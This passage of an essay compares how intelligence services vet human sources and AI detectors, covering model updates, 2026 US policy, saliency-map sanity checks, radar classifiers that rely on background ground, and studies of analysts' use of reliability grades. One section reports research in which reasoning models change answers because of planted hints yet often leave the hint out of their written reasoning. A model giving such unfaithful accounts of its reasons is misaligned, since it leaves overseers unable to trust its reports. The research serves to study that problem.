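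An accreditation applies to the model the examiners tested. Suppose engineers retrain the invented classifier, and the new version marks 95 of the same 100 storage sites. It might have gained seven sites and lost four. If all four lay beside railway lines, an analyst who had learned over two years to trust the old version near railways would now be trusting the new one where it was worse, although the average had improved. O'Neil and colleagues advise revalidating a chatbot after an update, and that advice suits detectors just as well.

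A clerk who serves as a source may forget things, fall out with his colleague or move to the pensions office, but most of what made him reliable lasts from one month to the next. An update can change every weight in a network overnight, even though the network's name stays the same.

When a detection model is updated, the agency can keep a copy of the old version. Engineers can run both versions on the same thousands of images and send every case where they disagree to specialists before the new one goes into service. A case officer cannot test a human source against his earlier self in this way. Comparing versions becomes less reliable if the engineers use the same test images every time, because they will tend to keep whichever version happens to suit those images. Each round therefore needs new confirmed cases, which are the data they have least of.

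These audits are impossible if a supplier updates a model without telling the agency using it. An agency controls updates to a detector on its own computers, but it depends on the contract when a company runs the detector remotely.

### The American and British rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in military and intelligence work and is addressed to officials including the director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA and FBI. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the AI that these agencies rely on must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and they must test it for security and reliability. Their contracts must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI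 system.

The last requirement seems to stem from the government's wish to stop suppliers from limiting how it uses their products, since the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The requirement is also useful because a supplier that cannot materially modify a model in service cannot quietly replace the one the agency tested, though the agency's own engineers still can.

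Mondaq's account mentions no required error rate for models, and the directives on human sources have the same gap. The president's budget office and the committee that sets security rules for national security systems are to issue detailed policy.

ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in 2024, and its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless a warning told readers so. ODNI's Directive 505 still requires notice of AI's part in producing data, with exceptions for operations and secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to legal protections. EPIC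 is mainly concerned with privacy and constitutional rights. Analysts have a narrower reason to regret the loss of the old rule, which gave them a better chance of knowing when a report came from a machine.

The question is pressing now that the CIA has produced a report without human authors. At NGA, Bredenkamp promises that people will remain "in the loop on decisions that matter the most", which leaves open who will choose those decisions. Whitworth was more specific, naming targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as areas where a person may need to double-check the model.

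Britain has published less. In a 2024 directive on dependable AI, the Ministry of Defence requires its teams to manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life. In a study that year for GCHQ and the staff who support the Joint Intelligence Committee, the Alan Turing Institute recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence assessment, but the recommendation is not binding.

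### The two procedures compared

| Check | A human source | A detector |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, files, people who know him | Version number and a digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Access | Investigators can check his job, contacts and movements | Specialists can judge whether the image could show the target, but perhaps not whether the model uses that part of it |
| Accuracy | A modest number of reports, many of which nobody can confirm | Thousands of known cases, where enough examples exist |
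| Deliberate tests | Few, and he may notice them | Any number, and it behaves the same each time |
| Change | Gradual, and an officer can ask about it | Sudden at retraining, but engineers can compare versions |
| Withdrawal | The service recalls his reports | The agency recalls one version's detections and runs the images again |

Most rows favour the detector, and access is the main exception. An investigator who finds out that the clerk has changed jobs learns something about every report the clerk has filed since, including those on subjects no satellite can see. Engineers who test a detector, by contrast, find only the failures that their test images contain.

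The clerk has this advantage only if someone actually investigates him. Where the FBI's reviews consisted of database checks and a reading of one year of the file, a model that independent testers had run on thousands of images from each kind of terrain would have been vetted more thoroughly, even if it were opaque. The analyst would still need to see the test results, and neither NGA's published label nor the American rules guarantee that she will.

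Errors are also easier to correct with a detector than with a human source. If engineers discover that one version marks snow-covered fields as missile sites, they can list every detection it made, run the stored images through a corrected version and see which detections disappear. The CIA and the Pentagon could recall Curveball's reports, but they could not work out what an honest source in his place would have said. To correct a detector's errors this way, engineers need the model's version number recorded on each detection and on every assessment that relies on it.

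## Laboratory tests: questioning a person and questioning a model

An analyst vets a source to judge its general reliability, and can question it to check a single report. The earlier calculation assumed that questioning would expose four bad reports out of five, but the real success rate depends on whether a source can accurately explain how a report came about. Psychologists have long tested whether people's explanations of their answers match what produced them, and researchers now run similar tests on models.

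### What a debriefing yields

The US Army's manual for soldiers who question human sources, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), covers prisoners as well as willing informants, and case officers in other services may work differently. The manual's basic method is to ask who, what, where, when, how and why about one topic, then follow up until the source has nothing to add. If a clerk says that "the ministry" moved some crates, the questioner asks which directorate and which officials moved them, and who else was involved.

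The manual has extra rules for anything the source did not witness. The questioner must record which person or document the information came from, which organisation that person belongs to, and when and in what circumstances the source learned it. These details go into the report as a comment, and the service can compare them with what it knows of the source's movements. If the clerk says that his colleague told him about the crates over lunch in the canteen on 3 March, but travel records show that the clerk was abroad that day, the officer has found a serious problem without knowing anything about missiles.

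Other questions test the source himself. A control question asks about something the service has recently confirmed. A wrong answer may be a lie, but the manual notes that the source may also have misunderstood, his knowledge may be out of date, or the service's own fact may no longer be true. A repeat question asks for the same information later in different words. Answers that match word for word are a warning sign, because a liar who has memorised a story tends to recite it. This test is useless on a detector, because it always gives the same image the same score.

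The manual advises against leading questions, partly because a source who is frightened or hoping for a reward tends to give the answer he thinks the questioner wants. O'Neil and colleagues warn that chatbots can be led in the same way.

According to the manual, an analyst may just advise the questioner before a debriefing, or she may watch, sit in, join the questioning or, after training, do most of it herself. The questioner stays in charge throughout. As the analyst's part grows, the technical quality of the information usually improves, but the questioner loses rapport with the source and some of his ability to judge whether the source is truthful.

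An analyst can seldom do more than suggest questions for the case officer to put to a spy in a hostile capital. When another service runs the source, she may not be able to do even that, as the Americans found with Curveball.

### Altering a detector's input

Engineers can question a detector by changing part of an image and running it again. They can also search for the smallest change that lowers the score below the detection threshold. Sometimes that change is one a person would understand, such as the removal of a loading crane, and sometimes it is a faint pattern of altered pixels that nobody would notice.

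Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, altered images to find out what radar recognition of vehicles depends on. For more than 25 years researchers have tested such recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks name the right type about 99 per cent of the time. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained networks on what remained. These networks still named the right type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

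They could do this because the ground around each type of vehicle looks much the same in the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the link to the ground's texture and how strongly the vehicle stands out from it.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes, then tested them on new images from those scenes and on three cluttered scenes not used in training. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

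| What the network received | Correct on familiar scenes | Correct on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the ground outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On new scenes, networks given the whole image did worse than networks given only the square, so the ground was misleading them. A descriptor that gave the 96.8 per cent figure would have been accurate but would have badly misled an analyst looking at a new place.

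More radar training did not fix the problem. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On MSTAR it matched the other network's 99.1 per cent on whole images, but with the vehicle blanked out it scored 79.2 per cent, about six points higher than the other network. The two networks would have had identical descriptors, although SARATR-X relied more on the ground.

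Shaya trained a new network for each kind of input, so the results show only how much information the ground provides. A network trained on whole images might use less of it. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya describes, comes closer to what an analyst would want to know. They removed the ground from the test images of a classifier that was already trained. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, close to the 27 per cent it reached when they removed the vehicle. But the classifier had never been trained on images with blank areas, and this may account for part of the fall.

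Shaya also tested networks that lacked examples of some vehicles at the angle from which the radar was looking. When a network lacked them for every type, at a gap of 45 degrees, it was right 22.4 per cent of the time. When it lacked them for only a few types, its accuracy on those types fell to 9.0 per cent, because it assigned most of their images to the types it had examples of at that angle. A person can say that he has never seen a vehicle from that side, but these networks had to choose one of the 40 names.

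### Maps of the pixels that influenced a score

Some methods mark on the image the pixels that influenced the score. The simplest calculates how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. In the missile example, the analyst would see the warehouse with a bright patch over, say, the roof.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change as its weights are replaced. The simple method described above passed this test, as did GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same map even when every weight was random.

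With integrated gradients, a popular method, the record of which pixels counted for and against the answer became random almost immediately. But the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map, so a person could easily have accepted it.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels and could only guess on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. The researchers noted that some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training. An analyst who saw a warehouse outlined in this way might mistake the outline for the model's reason for detecting it.

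According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), randomising only the upper layers leaves some of the network's internal activity nearly unchanged, so a good map should stay partly the same. Failing these checks is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seemed in 2018. A noisy method can also do well on them because its noise changes.

Methods that look inside the network also produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that matched the emotions in the photographs, because it tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. The paper reports similar results from a language network with random weights, whose internal activity appeared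 to distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A standard statistical correction removes the simplest errors of this kind. Others score well above chance, and researchers can expose them only by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a test of sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into features that a person can label. The features scored about as well for ease of labelling in random networks as in trained ones. They may still be real features of the text, which can pass through a random network largely intact, but then they reveal nothing about what the network learned.

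Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. A network may also contain more than one route to the same answer, so when engineers disable one, another takes over and the score hardly changes. They could wrongly conclude that the disabled route did not matter.

Saliency maps can still expose real faults. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied GradCAM to a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on MSTAR, and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. The blanking experiments support that finding. Saliency maps are most useful when someone tests what they suggest by changing the image.

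### Asking a language model for its reasons

Unlike a detector, a language model can answer questions in words. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out their working before they answer, and an analyst could read this working as she would read a source's account of how he knew something. Researchers call the working *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

In the usual test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the model's written working mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1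 in 39 per cent. The working that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length and detail did not indicate that a model had disclosed the hint.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. They answered 498 questions with and without hints, and in 10,276 cases they switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their working in 69.7 per cent of these cases, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with the size of the model and more with the kind of hint. When the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, models acknowledged it 79.4 per cent of the time, but when it was a claim that they had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it only 35.5 per cent of the time.

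DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test against 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher figures should not be read as a year's progress. Even within Young's study, a second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent. These tests show that a model's working often omits something that influenced its answer, but the percentages depend heavily on how the experimenters pose the questions and count acknowledgements.

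Young also compared the models' written reasoning with the final answers that a user would read. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A service that passes only the final answer to its analysts may leave out the part of the model's account that they most need.

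*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Searching for the hint's wording can also produce the opposite error, because a model may mention a hint that did not affect its answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided hints in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, partly because better models are harder to mislead, so tests that use hints may stop revealing anything. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and collected their explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation.

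Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

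But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though an analyst relying on that principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight again.

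### How well people explain themselves

People do badly on some tests of this kind. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known experiment, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and strongly tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they gave reasons but did not mention the position.

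Philosophers still argue about what the stocking experiment proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who use it to discredit introspection are wrong about what introspection should reveal. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and chose one, but not know that their position had affected her.

The choice-blindness experiments seem more damaging. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of them, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They did not point out the swap at the time in 87 per cent of these trials, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

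People who said nothing may still have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the computer showed the rejected picture, whether or not the person said anything, and participants often admitted afterwards that they had noticed. Wider pupils alone do not prove that someone noticed a swap, but together with the admissions they suggest that many people were too hesitant or polite to object.

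Asking again also helps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable faces looked, and the experimenters then showed them three altered ratings as their own. The participants missed about 41 per cent of the alterations. When the experimenters revealed that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the false rating in only 3 per cent of cases. This supports the Army's use of repeat questions, since a clerk may not correct a case officer's misunderstanding unless asked to.

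In controlled settings, people can also describe their own choices fairly well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weight people said they gave each feature of an option with the weight that best fitted their choices. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 is a perfect match. Between a third and a half of participants also identified the whole method they had used, two to three times as many as guessing would produce.

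These results can't be used to rank people against models, because the tasks and measures differ. Both give accounts of their own reasoning that are informative but sometimes badly wrong, so the idea that people can see into their own minds doesn't support the precedent.

### What each can answer about a missile move

The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but they could have said which shop they were in and who had asked them to choose. A case officer mostly asks about facts like these, and the service can check the answers even if the clerk is a poor judge of his own reasons.

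Part of a detection's history is even easier to trace, because engineers know exactly which image produced the score and when the satellite took it. They lack the link between the radar image and the claim about missiles.

Suppose the clerk has reported the eleven crates, and two days later the classifier flags a warehouse at the same depot with a score of 0.94. The analyst sends the same questions to the case officer and the engineers. The classifier and all the answers are hypothetical.

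| Question | The clerk, through his case officer | The detector, through its engineers |
|---|---|---|
| How do you know? | A colleague who loaded the crates told him on 3 March | The score came from one radar image taken on 5 March |
| What did you observe, and what did you infer? | He saw no crates. His colleague said "parts for the northern brigade", and he assumed missiles | The image shows a warehouse, a yard and a rail siding. Nobody can separate the steps from these to "storage site" |
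| What would have changed your answer? | He can only guess | Covering the warehouse lowers the score to 0.91, and covering the siding lowers it to 0.22 |
| Could it be something else? | Yes, the brigade also uses pumps, and he could ask his colleague at some risk | It has no answer, but the engineers can look for ordinary warehouses that it marked |
| What else has moved? | He names a driver who made two earlier trips | The engineers run it on every depot in the region the same afternoon |
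| Why now? | He has heard talk of an exercise | It has no answer |

The clerk's second answer changes the report by showing that "missile parts" was his own conclusion. The analyst now knows to look for evidence of what the northern brigade has ordered. The service can also check whether the colleague and the driver exist and what their duties are.

The detector's answer about the siding is useful in a different way, because it gives the engineers something to count in their test images. The detector marked 92 of 100 storage sites and 30 of 1,000 ordinary warehouses in those images, so its overall likelihood ratio is 0.92 divided by 0.03, or about 31. Ninety of the storage sites had a siding, and the detector marked 88 of those. Sixty of the ordinary warehouses had one, and it marked 24 of those. Among buildings with a siding, the likelihood ratio is therefore 88/90 divided by 24/60, or only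 about 2.4.

This matters if the analyst had already noticed the siding and raised her estimate because of it. The siding alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.06, or 15. If she treated the detection as independent evidence, she would multiply 15 by 31 and move from a prior of 1 per cent to about 82 per cent. The correct combined ratio is 15 times 2.4, or about 37, which raises her estimate to only 27 per cent. Asking the clerk where he heard the story prevents the same error with people, because it can reveal that two sources heard it from the same colleague.

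The engineers could find this out without an explanation of the network's calculations only because the score depended on something they could name and count. If the score had depended on a texture spread across the whole roof, covering one patch at a time might have lowered it only slightly, and they would have had nothing to look for in the other images.

Covering the siding also can't show whether sidings still distinguish the detector's targets from ordinary depots, as they did in the test images. If the ministry has spent the past year building sidings at ordinary depots, the detector has lost most of its apparent skill. The clerk works in the transport directorate, so his case officer could ask him whether this has happened.

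## Studies of analysts: how reliability labels and machine advice are used

Case officers and engineers can ask questions like these, but an analyst mostly has to work from the descriptor or grade on the report. The argument for treating the clerk and the classifier alike assumes that the analyst understands such labels well enough to be guided by them. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how people interpret these labels, mostly using the letters and numbers of the Admiralty code, which are easier to vary in an experiment than written descriptions of a secret source.

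### How officers assign the grades

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of the grades that US Army officers gave to reports during a field exercise. Fewer than half the reports had a grade. Although the letter and the number should be independent, 87 per cent of the grades were A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6. B2 alone, "usually reliable" and "probably true", made up 74 per cent.

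Three-quarters of the graded reports received a B2, so the grade does little to separate good reports from bad ones. An analyst who sees a B2 should hardly change her estimate unless officers gave that grade much more often to true reports than to false ones.

Baker and Mace later asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports and compared their grades with the instructors' answers. The officers' number grades differed from the instructors' about half the time, and their letter grades differed less often. A flow chart that broke the grading into simple questions did not help.

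Officers may also base the number on the letter, according to research from the 1970s that Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite. They then give a report a 3 because it came from a C source. An analyst who takes the 3 as a separate judgment of the content counts the source's reputation twice, just as she would count the rail siding twice if she treated the detection as independent evidence.

### What the grades mean to their readers

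Samet studied how 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. Of these, 21 had used the scales in earlier jobs. The captains reread the Army manual's section on grading, did a series of tasks on paper, and repeated the tasks two weeks later. Twelve others finished both sessions, but Samet left them out because some of their answers were incoherent.

In one task, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day. They saw only the source's reliability letter and estimated the chance of an attack. Their average estimates were 86 per cent for an A source, 73 for B, 57 for C, 36 for D and 18 for E.

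Each captain's estimates stayed fairly steady over the two weeks but differed widely from those of other captains. For a "fairly reliable" source, the estimates ran from 40 to 80 per cent, and the range for "possibly true" was the same. If two captains started with the same prior, the one who answered 80 per cent treated the report as six times stronger evidence than the one who answered 40.

The captains agreed much more closely on the order of the grades. When Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation was 0.89. The captains could therefore use the grades to judge which of two reports to believe more, but not how much to believe either.

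The number also influenced the captains more than the letter did. Lowering the letter by two grades reduced their estimates about as much as lowering the number by one. A report graded E1 came from an unreliable source but was confirmed by others, and on average the captains gave it about a three in four chance of being true. They gave a report graded A5 only 38 per cent. Individual estimates for E1 ranged from about a third to certainty. When Samet asked which rating they would rather have, 35 of the 37 chose the number.

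This is a problem for the third line of the argument, which rests on vetting and record alone. The letter reflects the source's record, but the captains gave more weight to the number, which depends largely on whether a report fits the other evidence. A classifier with excellent test results might deserve an A or a B. But if it marks a warehouse that nobody else has reported on, the detection gets a 6, because nobody can judge its truth from other evidence. For readers who weigh the ratings as the captains did, a good record would do little to offset the 6.

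The captains may have been right to prefer the number, which the Army manual defined as the probability that the report was true given all other available information. An officer who followed that definition might already have considered the source's record, and a reader who then adjusted for the letter would be counting the record twice. The manual told the captains to treat the letter and the number as independent, but 27 of the 37 expected them to be correlated. Twenty-four said that they could not truly judge the two separately.

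Samet suggested replacing both ratings with one figure for the likelihood that a report is true, which would take account of the source's measured record. Brown and Shuford had already argued for numbers in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (1973), partly because someone can score them later. If an officer rates 100 reports as 70 per cent likely to be true and 50 prove true, he has been overconfident. To check "usually reliable" in the same way, someone must first decide what it means. When the captains were asked how a single scale should look, 18 wanted words and numbers together, 11 wanted only numbers and eight wanted only words.

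### Newer experiments with working analysts

Kelly and colleagues tested 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and 175 members of the public from an online panel in Canada and the United States. Participants saw grades such as A5 or E1 with no report attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they were to use it. The experimenters asked most questions twice to see whether the answers changed.

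The analysts thought that E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they rated A5 as more trustworthy, so the same person could prefer either report depending on whether the question asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. In the other pairs, where the grades were less extreme, the letter and the number had about equal influence on judgments of accuracy. This differs from Samet's result, perhaps because his captains had a specific attack to think about.

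For each of the four extreme grades (A1, A5, E1 and E5), analysts were also more likely to say they would use the information the more accurate they thought it was. Ratings of trustworthiness made no clear difference to their answers once perceived accuracy was taken into account. This fits the philosophical point that an estimate can leave out the "extra factor" in trust. But the study recorded only the analysts' stated intentions, not their actual use of information.

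An earlier study by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found that analysts answered less consistently when the letter and the number were mismatched. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring method had produced this result, because it tended to give lower errors to extreme answers, and matching grades such as A1 and E5 attract extreme answers. When they used a different method, the effect disappeared in both their own data and the earlier data, and answers were most consistent for moderately mismatched grades such as A3. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and it gives no good reason to avoid mismatched grades.

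The public's answers followed much the same pattern as the analysts', so familiarity with the code seems to make little difference to how people read it. But Kelly and colleagues caution that an experienced analyst is not necessarily an expert in the code, and about 38 per cent of their analysts did not say they knew the two scales.

Samet's study and the one by Kelly and colleagues measured agreement and consistency, not accuracy. The camp and its attackers were imaginary, so estimates could not be checked against real events. An analyst who always reads a B rating, "usually reliable", as 73 per cent is consistent, but her estimate is too high if her service's B sources are right only half the time. The experiments also left out the prose descriptions of sources that American analysts read. A phrase such as "a colleague who handled the shipment" might help a reader more than a letter grade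 would, or it might leave more to her imagination.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes two experiments that found limits on how reliably people can apply the criteria in the American Directive 203. One criterion is whether a product properly describes the quality of its sources. If readers cannot agree whether a report meets that standard, supervisors will struggle to enforce it.

### How intelligence professionals come to trust AI systems

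Research on analysts and AI consists mostly of interviews and exercises, because few analysts are available for experiments and their systems are often secret. Dorton and Harper asked American intelligence professionals about times they gained or lost trust in an AI system at work, and collected 30 incidents. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dorton re-examined these incidents to find out how other people's dealings with a system affected the user's trust.

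He found 27 examples. In ten, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system. In seven, it depended on the people who chose or labelled the training data. One participant distrusted a system because its labellers had been inexperienced and could not answer "I don't know", so every doubtful image received a definite label. In four examples, someone who had not used the system confirmed its output, as when another intelligence cell reported that a threat the AI had identified was in the area.

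Much like a careful analyst asking about the clerk, these participants wanted to know who had prepared a model, whether those people were competent, and whether anyone independent agreed. Their answers suggest that professionals can transfer some habits from human sources to machines without understanding a model's calculations. The evidence can't show how common this is, because participants chose which incident to describe and relied on memory. Dorton also concedes that bad labelling may have made a system perform badly, in which case the user was reacting to its errors.

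Some of the incidents concern people who relied on a system too much. Two participants lost trust because colleagues who used the AI no longer knew enough about the work to spot its mistakes. Another described analysts who needed a month or more to find the right answer. By then, other people had "latched on to the AI output", and the analysts had to tell them it was wrong. The analysts' answer was also a range, which those people found less satisfying than the AI's single figure.

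In *SmartBook* (2023), researchers gave ten intelligence analysts and two Canadian government decision-makers a system that writes situation reports and shows the sources behind its statements. The participants checked those sources closely at first but less as they got used to the system, and the researchers compared this to the way people come to trust a human analyst. Two participants said their trust depended on how much harm an error would do.

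Checking less can be sensible. If the first 50 citations are sound, the 51st probably is too, and an analyst's time is limited. But the researchers did not report whether users missed errors once they were checking less. The handlers of the two sources that O'Neil and colleagues describe also had little reason to ask questions while the reports were proving accurate. *SmartBook* tested something easier to check than the warehouse classifier, because a user could open the cited document.

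### What senior officials wanted from a classifier

The most direct evidence on how decision-makers treat an opaque finding comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the British study from the Alan Turing Institute that recommended formal accreditation for AI systems. The study included interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and assessment staff, and a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election. The exercise used invented findings from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

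The officials examined these findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. A minority asked how the model had performed in the past, how experts had tested it and how its developers had trained it. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They thought the findings alone could justify further investigation but not high-stakes action.

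A good source descriptor or an accreditation could meet several of these requests, such as those for a record and for somebody competent to vouch for the model. One official wanted "authoritative statements" on each model's strengths and limits, and another could not decide without expert assurance about the model. But the officials also wanted interpretable evidence, which vouching does not provide. Hughes and colleagues expect the demand for assurance to fall as people get used to AI. If they are right, the officials were cautious partly because AI was unfamiliar to them, and one did say, "I know so little about AI, I just didn't feel confident enough".

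The exercise had no comparison group, such as another 16 officials given the same finding from an agent in the group that threatened the election. The claim that AI received more scrutiny rests on a contrast with normal practice, which may include too little scrutiny, as it did with the source on trial in 2002. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more careful.

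British ministers and senior officials have little time, and they usually take an assessment's confidence rating at face value because they trust the process behind it. Hughes and colleagues want to fit AI into that arrangement. An analyst would receive the technical details, such as error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. She would reduce them to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency, and combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help her choose the wording of the final assessment, and readers who wanted more detail could ask for a technical annex.

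### Whether an error rate is clearer than a phrase

The captains in Samet's study disagreed about what "fairly reliable" meant. A stated error rate removes that problem, because everyone who reads the invented classifier's test results has the same figures. People can still draw very different conclusions from them.

Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result to 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95 per cent. Those who gave it ignored how rare the disease is. An analyst would make the same mistake if she took a low false-alarm rate to mean a high chance of missiles.

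The invented classifier's likelihood ratio is about 31 everywhere, if its test results hold, but the meaning of a detection changes with the region.

| Storage sites among the buildings searched | Detections that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% |

A single rating of statistical confidence for the model would be the same in all four rows. It would have the defect that Tucker found in the Admiralty code, since nothing combines it with the prior. An agency could do the arithmetic for its analysts and write, "In this region, about 24 in every 100 of these detections are real." Someone could later check that proportion by inspecting the marked buildings. The clerk could similarly write, "Of the ten reports that we could check, eight were right," which would also show how few reports the judgment rests on.

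Nobody seems to have directly tested whether analysts read such a sentence more accurately than a phrase. Samet's work suggests they would disagree less about its meaning, and the doctors' answers suggest they would do better with the calculated proportion than with raw error rates.

Experiments with online workers give a rough idea of how accuracy figures and explanations affect people's use of machine advice. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they then saw for themselves, which could change the effect of the stated figure. An analyst who seldom learns whether a detection was right cannot rely on experience to correct a stated figure. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations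 did not help them reject bad advice.

Intelligence analysts might use explanations better than online workers do, since they know the subject and are trained to be sceptical. But a saliency map that looks plausible and explains nothing could still mislead them.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Studies have found that professionals sometimes give advice too much weight and sometimes too little. In experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), people who made forecasts for a living in national security gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

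Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found a similar excess of caution in a different task. They asked 32 intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones before and after half an hour's training. Across 2,544 judgments, the training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real photographs, which analysts identified correctly 14.2 points more often, so before the training they had been rejecting many genuine images. The analysts were not asked to rely on a model, but the results show that a sceptical analyst can reject good evidence and that a short course can help.

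Whether people rely more on a machine or a person also depends on who the person is. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, participants judged whether a machine had written news stories, with advice from peers, linguistic experts or ChatGPT. They relied on ChatGPT more than on their peers. The comparison with experts varied between rounds of the experiment, and in 2025 participants relied more on the experts. Their answers improved mainly when they relied on good advice. The participants were not intelligence analysts, and unlike the clerk, neither their peers nor the experts had secret access.

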